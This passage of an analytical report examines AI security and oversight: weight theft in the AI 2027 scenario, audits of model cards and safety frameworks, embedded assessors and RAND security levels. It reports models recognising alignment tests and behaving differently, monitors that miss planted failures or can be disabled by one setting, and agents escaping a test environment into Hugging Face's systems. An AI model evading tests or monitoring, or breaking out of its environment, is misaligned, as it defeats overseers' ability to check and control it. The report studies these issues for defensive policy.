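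The argument also depends on the thief being able to use what it steals. In *AI 2027*, China gets Agent-2 running but advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. It is about six months behind before the theft and two months behind by August 2027. The scenario has no version without the theft, so it doesn't show how much of that change the theft caused.

Research secrets are also worth stealing, and Dean expected them to be significantly harder to protect than weights. Weights fill terabytes, but an employee can carry an important research idea in their head. A rival can also hire away staff, make the same discoveries itself, or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

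Other American companies may be close behind too. In a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leader is only about a month ahead of its American competitors, while China is more than six months behind. Even if the leader prevented all Chinese theft, it could slow down for only about a month before losing its lead, unless the American companies agreed to slow down together. In *AI 2027*, the nearest competitors are three to nine months behind. One of its authors has since said he thinks the race is closer than he realised when they wrote it.

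Finally, the company has to use its lead for safety. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to stop using Agent-4, managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and China is two months behind. A longer lead might have changed the decision. But the company might also have used the extra time to build new products or extend its lead further, since security doesn't commit a company to spending the time it gains on safety.

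*AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers after a quick vetting and trains a less capable model whose reasoning people can follow. By December, the company has reached SL4 or SL5 security but has lost its lead. It regains one because the president makes five other American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Strong security helps prevent another theft, but it doesn't give OpenBrain the lead it needs to slow down.

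One participant in the discussion of model theft doubted that better security would calm the race, arguing that a country that can't inspect its rival's model may assume the worst, and that a country has less reason to race ahead if others can immediately copy its advances. Others replied that a stolen model would not only inform its new owner but could also help build the next model. This reply is stronger the more AI research a model can do, so it is strongest in the situation these plans are meant for.

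### Where the extra time comes from

The plans also differ in where the time for safety work comes from. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) orders four plans by how much political support they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is for a small team with little support and limited computing power from its company.

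Security matters especially in Plans B and C, where a theft would eliminate the time set aside for safety. In Plan D, a longer lead may achieve little because the company hasn't agreed to spend it on safety.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over AGI development, without recommending that it do so. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time the computing power behind a model rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. These reports could reveal dangers during training or internal use, for which a model card published at release would come too late.

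For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence messages. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took to get critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

| Measure | Hobbhahn's plan | *AI 2027* | Hastings-Woodhouse's government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | Tests essential; public explanations lower priority | Outsiders test only what the company releases | Early internal reports, audits and a board that can refuse further training |
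| Security of weights | Essential, but SL5 probably not achievable in full | SL3 at the time of the theft; SL4–5 in the slowdown ending | A response to theft prepared in advance |
| Staff | No large unmonitored training jobs | Clearances after the theft; one spy remains | Protected channels for dissent and whistleblowing |
| Safety research | Detecting and containing a scheming AI comes first | Outside researchers join in the slowdown ending | Separate teams for different approaches |

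The AI Futures Project has since published its own recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that gives both countries time because neither has to fear that the other is racing ahead. The proposal would also force AI companies to be more open about their work, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

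Such a deal would create time for safety work without relying on one country's lead. Disclosure matters more than in Hobbhahn's plan, because each government needs to know whether the other is keeping its word. But Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the proposal a wish list, and explaining in detail how a deal would work doesn't show that the two governments will make one.

### The assumptions after 2026

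AI has sped up AI research, as these authors assumed. Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the scenario. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked.

METR's estimate for Anthropic allows a rough comparison with the scenario's schedule. *AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and its figures for AI's contribution cover only the algorithms. If total progress has doubled and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, then AI assistance has made algorithmic progress about 2.6 times as fast as before. The scenario's figure reaches 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would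 be close to schedule. But METR's range for total progress is 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so the figure for algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 1.5, the scenario's level in early 2026, to just above the scenario's level in March 2027.

It is not yet clear whether AI could replace a top researcher by 2027, as Hobbhahn assumed. He thought it might even happen by the end of 2025 or in 2026. OpenAI's agents were well short of that in October 2026, when they completed only about a third of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

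*AI 2027* was also right that companies would use unreleased models to speed up their research. It was too pessimistic about outside access, at least at Anthropic, which let METR examine its research from the inside.

Hobbhahn's three-month limit on delay now seems less certain to reflect what people inside the companies want. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. His appeal doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular delay.

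*AI 2027* sets the theft of a model's weights in February 2027, so the events of 2026 can't settle whether it was right about the theft. When Dean wrote the security supplement, there was a strong consensus among the security professionals he cites that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. A company might not notice such a theft, or might keep it quiet, so a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that the weights were safe.

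## Audits of model cards and safety frameworks

Much of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the company that made it, which decides which tests to run, which results to publish, and when. Several groups of researchers now grade these publications, and a few assessors have worked inside the companies to see what the publications omit.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, so a page or two was enough. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), a card was meant to cover the model's intended use, how its developers tested it, how well it performed, and its limitations.

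Frontier companies now use model cards for a much broader purpose. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes system cards and safety reports as release documents that have to explain a model to regulators, journalists, developers and future users without disclosing everything about how the company built it. Some are more than 200 pages long, but the level of detail varies greatly between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had published about tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. One company devoted sixteen pages to these tests and another devoted three. A third reported expert red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour, but gave no quantitative results.

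### The card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, is about 28,000 words long, or roughly two hours' reading. The word count comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents 28 such documents from nine companies as trading cards so that readers can compare them. According to the site's summary, Astra's main results at launch were in advanced mathematics and in learning unfamiliar games. Astra also completed scientific workflows, but left a substantial part of the work in business-process tests unfinished.

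Outsiders checked both of the main results. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, scored Astra at 97.6% on the hardest problems, compared with the 98% OpenAI cites. For the games benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Free Systems lists a score of 99.9, which ARC Prize measured with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize measured 62.7% on the same day with the standard software it uses to compare companies. Both results are genuine, but someone who sees only the 99.9 could badly misjudge Astra's lead over its rivals.

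The card also has a section on alignment tests by Apollo Research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), who work at Apollo, cite this section in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* as evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. The outside testers are therefore warning readers not to rely too heavily on such tests.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court or regulator had ruled on this when the article appeared. If the accusation is correct, the public cannot read OpenAI's loss-of-control assessment, which is the one that matters most if AI systems are about to take over AI research.

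### What the audits found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers behind the first edition, in 2023, gathered public information on ten companies, scored it, let the companies contest the scores and then published the results. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, and fourteen did.

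AI companies' average transparency score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Both companies were in the previous edition and fell much further than the average, so the new criteria probably don't explain all of their decline. Meta published no technical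 report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

The index covers much more than catastrophic risk, including training data, computing power and what happens after release. IBM's score of 95 is useful to a business deciding whether to buy IBM's models, but IBM isn't one of the companies trying to automate AI research. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which reviewed 100 model cards, is more relevant to safety. Technical categories of information appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The review only checked whether a topic was present, so a company could meet the standard with one vague sentence.

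Model cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, often contain vague sentences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds many warnings about harmful content that don't explain how anyone tested for it. How much a card covers safety depends more on which company wrote it than on how popular the model is. If users were demanding better safety information, the cards for popular models would probably include it.

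A more demanding audit checks whether an outsider could verify a claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its training method makes a model refuse 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its restrictions. To verify this, an outsider would need the prompts, the scoring rules, the principles used in training and the version of the model the company tested. The paper finds that companies typically publish neither the prompts nor the scoring rules. Withholding the prompts is reasonable because attackers could use them, but the harm in publishing the scoring rules is less clear.

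Reviewers of safety frameworks have similar complaints. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies are publishing fuller frameworks, but with "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its letter grades depend on judgement, but anyone can check whether a framework contains a numerical threshold.

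Short timelines also make it harder for all these audits to keep up with new models. Free Systems dates 24 of its 28 models between February and September 2026, or about one every ten days. The transparency index comes out once a year at most, and Exame was still reporting the 2025 scores in October 2026. An annual audit can shame a company into better practices, but the company has usually replaced the model by the time the audit appears.

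### Models at work before release

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean companies delegating AI research to AI agents, which first write the code, then review it, and eventually decide what to do next. Model reports each cover one model and are published at its public release. They therefore come too late for models the company already uses internally, and they don't show how far handoff has gone. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

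The companies have volunteered some information about how they use AI internally. For example, Anthropic reports that AI monitors on its most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

That figure may be less worrying than it sounds. Most transcripts are presumably harmless, and if the monitors were reliable, people would not need to read many. The number of serious problems that get past both the monitors and the reviewers matters more. Apollo has measured what the monitors miss by planting failures in real agent transcripts from systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

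In one proposed test, testers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past every layer of safeguards. American airport security already tests X-ray operators in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their screens. Under the same proposal, companies would also report how long it takes to stop a problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

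Reports on internal use would therefore close part of the gap. California already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The voluntary reports are difficult to compare because companies publish them irregularly and choose their own metrics. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal task force to write a common standard quickly. A first version need not take long, because it could start from numbers some companies already collect.

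### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if a dangerous model is more likely to fail it than a safe one. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from models the company had trained to be misaligned, such as "Hacker-Opus".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a well-aligned model passes a test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only half the time, a pass lowers your estimate to about 5.5%. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers your estimate only to about 9.5%. The company can truthfully report a pass in both cases, but in the second case the pass is almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

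One response is to restrict the safety claims a company can draw from its tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a procedure for this called TRACE. The evaluator states the exact claim, retests the model in a defined range of situations, and checks how it behaves without cues that might reveal the test. A claim that a model is safe might then become a claim about how it behaved under particular conditions, which is more honest but leaves open what the model would do under others. The paper also warns that the procedure could become "compliance theatre" if the developer alone decides which situations count.

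Another response is to monitor the model while it does real work, because a model that suspects every task is a test would have to behave well all the time. This depends on reliable monitoring, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its own. It also requires access to the company's internal systems, which outside testers usually lack.

### Assessors inside the company

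Outside evaluators have mostly tested models remotely, before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that they should instead work inside the company, with about the same access as the employees who assess the same risks. Such access is normal in other industries, with inspectors working on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

In March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's systems to misclassify the activity of internal agents, which made monitoring that activity much less likely. Nobody could have found this flaw by sending questions to the model, and METR described it as highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

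The second assessment came after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's autumn study of the pace of research at Anthropic was much longer.

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, August–October | Design by Charnock and colleagues |
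|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | One METR staff member | METR and Redwood Research | METR staff | Several organisations where needed |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days on site | Eleven weeks | Continuous |
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor agents | Agents' behaviour in the break-in | Speed-up of AI research | Monitoring, limits on agents, and alignment |
| Main weakness | Narrow scope | No chance to query the model involved | Most of the decisive evidence redacted | Few qualified evaluators |

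Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Any remaining serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government.

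Companies have reasons to hesitate, because an evaluator who sits in the office will overhear things and might later work for a competitor. The paper suggests vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before they join a rival, as some senior American bank examiners must before they work for a bank they supervised. It notes that with a waiting period, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor immediately.

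Companies' fear of embarrassment is harder to deal with. The paper mentions that contracts could even let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. That would undermine the arrangement, because companies would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad, leaving the public with mainly favourable reports. If companies insist on such a clause, evaluators should at least be free to announce when a company uses it.

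Current practice is far from this design, as METR's autumn assessment shows. In addition to the redactions, METR's planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They call the assessment the most extensive so far, and doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

Embedded assessment is one of the faster measures available, because a company can give a vetted evaluator a desk and a laptop within weeks. But few organisations are qualified to do it, and evaluators who move into company offices have less time to test models before release. If the critical period is a year away, placing one assessor at each leading company next month may be more useful than having a full inspectorate in 2029.

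### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

An assessor can tell whether a company is keeping its promises, but the company can also change them. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

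Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse the change. WBUR reports that the institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

Anthropic has a point that in a close race, a company that pauses alone for six months may only change who builds the dangerous system. But a close race is also when people would most want a company to be bound by its promises, and that is when the new condition releases Anthropic. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

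The old pledge was probably worth less than it appeared, since Anthropic could withdraw it and did so before it had required a long pause. Other companies' voluntary commitments are probably worth less than they appear for the same reason. The replacement still has some value. Anthropic published a risk report that set out its reasoning, which allowed METR to challenge the company's view of whether it had crossed its early-warning threshold. Someone who never expected a company to pause alone may reasonably prefer the reports to the pledge.

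Other commitments are so loosely worded that a company could hardly break them. In the frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that companies publish enough supporting evidence for outside experts to judge whether they are following their frameworks. That would help experts check a promise to run a particular test before release, but it would help little with a promise to do whatever seems appropriate.

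### What publication has changed

Tests can stop a release, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. It is harder to show that publishing test results changes what anyone does.

Audits have most clearly affected disclosure itself. After the first transparency index, companies prepared standardised reports for the second, set up internal processes to produce them and released information they had not released before. The 2025 scores suggest that some of these changes didn't last. The first index also influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. British lawmakers criticised Google for publishing its Gemini 2.5 model card late, but by then people were already using the model.

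Embedded assessment has moved faster. METR's first pilot was in March 2026, and by the autumn the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded assessors. METR's findings may have helped persuade them, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in between and would have put pressure on both companies anyway. None of these cases involves a company withholding a model, or a customer rejecting one, because of something in a published model card.

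California may provide a better example. In September, Anthropic voluntarily published figures on how much of its AI research its models lead. Pistillo and colleagues say that a state agency recommended making similar reporting mandatory about two months later, in a report dated 16 November. You would expect this sequence if voluntary disclosure leads to binding rules, but the recommendation still has to become law, which could take much longer.

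## Assessments of how well the companies are protected

Frontier companies say little publicly about how strong an attacker they could withstand. Most of what outsiders know comes from a small group of security specialists, who judge the companies against a scale RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. It identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It also defines a security level for each class, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

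| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers attacking at random | Standard security products, a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
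| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

At SL3, a company can work much like an ordinary technology firm. It keeps the weights in a central system, and authorised staff use them through software designed to prevent copying. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Even approved staff can't take large amounts of data out of the room. The company builds its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If the product breaks down, engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait.

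In 2024, RAND thought companies could not yet reach SL5. To do so, they would need equipment that nobody had developed, and probably help from national security agencies.

Each level is defined by the attackers a system should stop, and its list of measures is an estimate of what that takes. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. The definition of SL5 is therefore cautious, requiring that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations. A company could carry out every SL5 measure and still have its model weights stolen.

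Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. If a company guards its main systems perfectly but has a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere, a thief will take the copy. This makes it hard to give a whole company a single rating.

### Where the companies stand

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research estimated that most companies were between SL2 and SL3, perhaps five years from SL5. He had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, but he called the rating an informed guess. He based the five-year figure on RAND's interim report, which he read as suggesting that some of the necessary research could take that long, and he said he didn't know whether this was right. The main chapters of RAND's final report don't rate the companies or give a five-year figure.

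Lisa Thiergart gives a slightly higher estimate in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. She thinks most frontier companies are finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. She also says this is her own estimate, because the information isn't public.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent lead times. It estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. SL5 would take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. If companies still need a year to reach SL3, they have made little progress since Ladish's talk. But the estimates are for AI companies in general, and the paper doesn't rate any of them, so some may already be at SL3.

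Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 paper, and Ladish says that talking to them influenced his thinking a lot. Agreement among these three sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments would be. None of the three includes an inspection of a company's systems that others could check.

They also agree about the incentives. Ladish guesses that SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage. He expects commercial motives to take companies to SL3, and perhaps some to SL4. Gekker and colleagues add that the public gets most of the benefit of keeping out a hostile state, so they want governments to share the cost. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is already developing prototypes for a standard that companies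 could adopt. The companies' own security teams are also improving protection while trying not to slow development.

### Lead times beside the forecasts

Suppose a company had started work in July 2026, when the paper came out.

| Level | Lead time, according to Gekker and colleagues | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year | Mid-2027 |
| SL4 | Two to three years | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| SL5 | At least five years | Mid-2031 or later |

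The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027. On that forecast, SL3 would be ready at about the same time and SL5 about four years late. If AI passes the harder Metaculus test in October 2032, as users there expect, SL5 could be ready about a year before then. On the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates in the late 2040s, companies would have plenty of time.

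How long it would take to reach SL5 is very uncertain. Dean's security supplement to *AI 2027* estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 would take only about a year with top-priority government help. Even at that pace, a company that first needed a year to reach SL3 would not reach SL5 until mid-2028. A government emergency programme could make SL5 useful in many more scenarios, but probably not in the earliest ones.

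A company with short timelines should therefore finish SL3 as quickly as possible without counting on SL5. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for a company that needs several levels within a few years. Such a company should identify the slowest measures at the higher levels and start on them in parallel. Data centres may need a new design, for example, and extra work in 2028 can't make up for failing to choose a site in 2026.

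Lead times also affect what a company can promise. Anthropic has promised to protect its models better before AI doubles the pace of its research. If that protection takes a year to build, Anthropic has to start at least a year before then, so it has to predict when the doubling will happen.

### What security experts would do first

Gekker and colleagues set out to rank priorities for the whole field of AI security. They held scoping interviews with five of the 30 people they invited and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance. Seven more experts then estimated how much effort each project would take. The paper describes all these participants as more than 20 leaders and experts.

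The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's average importance by its average effort, and then by one more than the number of existing efforts. A project that nobody is working on can therefore score well even if few people think it matters much.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage | 46.9 | 0.18 |
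| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.8 | 0.14 |
| Rules for how AI agents interact with the outside world | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing the security of AI companies | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Government-supported background checks for sensitive staff | 24.2 | 0.48 |
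| A shared library of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The library has the highest cost-effectiveness score in the table, although its importance score is less than a fifth of the highest. Confidential computing ranks fourth for importance, and RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights. But it is hard to do and others are already working on it, so the formula gives it one of the lowest cost-effectiveness scores.

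The exact order of the projects isn't very reliable. The researchers converted ratings from one to five into points, with 100 for the top rating and only 10 for the one below it, so a project's score depends mainly on how many people gave it the top rating. With at most 14 raters, each leading project's score has a standard error of about 12 points, which is also about the gap between first and tenth place. The scores are precise enough to distinguish deterrence from a library of guidance, but not to show that deterrence matters more than confidential computing.

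Personnel vetting ranked outside the top ten for importance. The paper lists it as tenth for cost-effectiveness, but its score placed it eleventh. It moved up because the authors left out auditing, which came second, and counted it among the most important projects instead. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, so vetting's middling rank doesn't mean that experts are unconcerned about them. The workshop rated one particular remedy, government-supported background checks, and a company can also reduce the risk by giving fewer people access.

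Several authors could profit from the paper's advice, as they disclose. Gekker, Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming to frontier companies and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded it and own shares. Auditing methods and specifications for red-teaming ranked second and third by cost-effectiveness score, and both could bring Irregular more business. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

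The ranking is based on ratings by the experts consulted for the paper and, as a further precaution, RAND's independent reviewers knew about the interests when they checked it. But Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the organisers found participants largely through their professional networks. The results shouldn't be dismissed for this, especially since deterrence and intelligence sharing are jobs for governments. But on the value of audits and red-teaming, a ranking by people who don't sell those services would be more convincing.

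### The value of protection below SL5

Some people argue that any protection short of SL5 is useless. They worry that China will steal a leading model, leaving the leader no time to spare for safety, and they think criminals and disgruntled employees matter much less. If theft by China is the only concern, a company at SL3 has achieved little, because SL3 isn't meant to stop a state.

But even the most capable states have to choose their targets. By RAND's definitions, they can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A company that moves from SL3 to SL4 would therefore force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on it. Ladish similarly says that advanced states can break into almost any target but have to be selective because it is expensive.

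A state may also try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is then 65%. If better security reduced the chance per attempt to 2%, the total would fall to 18%. The company would still be below SL5, but it would probably keep its weights.

The lower security levels also reduce the number of groups that get hold of a model. A state that steals a dangerous model has its own reasons to keep it away from terrorists, while a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. The model's safety training would not help much. Ladish's group removed it from Meta's Llama 2, an openly available model, for a few hundred dollars.

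This benefit lasts only until an openly available model catches up, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China are open-weight. SL3 is therefore most useful when a closed model has a dangerous ability that no open model has yet. It is well worth having in that case, but a company at SL3 still shouldn't tell its government that its lead over China is safe.

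### What heavy security costs safety research

Strict security slows research, including research on making AI safe. Much of that work consists of training and testing the most capable model available to see how it behaves. Under strict security, researchers may have to wait for approval before each experiment and may not be allowed to use the newest model to speed up their own work. People who study what happens inside models could be slowed the most, because the data they need to take out of an isolated network might reveal something about the weights.

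RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software can reduce the conflict because it lets researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it. It works well for routine tests but is less helpful for unusual experiments that its designers didn't foresee, and studying deceptive models may need many of those.

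Suppose that heavy security slows safety research by 30%. Over three years, the company would lose about eleven months of safety work, which could be more than the lead it is trying to protect. This delay matters less if security slows the company's other research equally, because its dangerous models then arrive later too. The company can also save time by applying the strictest measures only to its most capable models, and only once those models are worth stealing. But it can adopt these measures quickly only if it has already built the facilities.

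Protecting research secrets would interfere even more with daily work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scale from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model. At the top two levels, they expect companies to separate staff into compartments and restrict researchers' travel and communication. These rules would hinder a spy trying to piece together the research, but they would also make it harder for a safety researcher to learn that another team has seen the same worrying behaviour.

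The secrets are valuable, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms made computing power about three times as effective each year. At that rate, a rival a year behind in technique, with a fifth of the leader's computing power, could steal the missing techniques and perform as if it had three fifths. The report finds that companies can probably start on the first three levels of protection now, and the first two would hardly burden their staff.

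### Sabotage

RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting models from tampering also matters, but leaves it out of the report. A foreign state could damage a rival's project without copying anything, for example by making a model less trustworthy or weakening the systems that monitor it.

Good protection against theft may do little to prevent someone from tampering with a model through its training data. Terabytes of weights are hard to move unnoticed, so a company can protect them by strictly limiting what leaves its network. But it has to keep bringing in large amounts of data to train its models, and checking all of that data is harder. A company that believes its model is well aligned may be especially exposed, because it will probably put fewer controls around the model.

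A rival state would usually gain more from stealing a model than from sabotaging it, so theft may remain the more common aim. Sabotage becomes more dangerous as AI takes over AI research, because an altered model could affect the design of its successors. Someone with short timelines should therefore want a company to spend part of its security budget on checking its training data and monitoring systems, even if the weights get slightly less protection.

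The 2024 list of threats also leaves out attacks by the model itself. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems that attack the computers they run on among the ten most cost-effective projects. Some measures against human thieves, such as limits on outgoing data, would also help defend against a model. But a model that writes a company's software is already inside many of the barriers meant to keep attackers out.

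### The record of thefts

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In October 2026, Reuters still knew of few cases of stolen weights.

Some specialists nevertheless suspect that states have stolen more. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected it had already happened, and Wiblin said in December 2026 that China may be stealing weights, but neither was reporting a known theft.

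Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that such a theft would become public. Hearing nothing should then lower your estimate only to 44%. But the silence isn't evidence of theft either, since there would also be no reports if nobody had stolen anything.

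### Distillation

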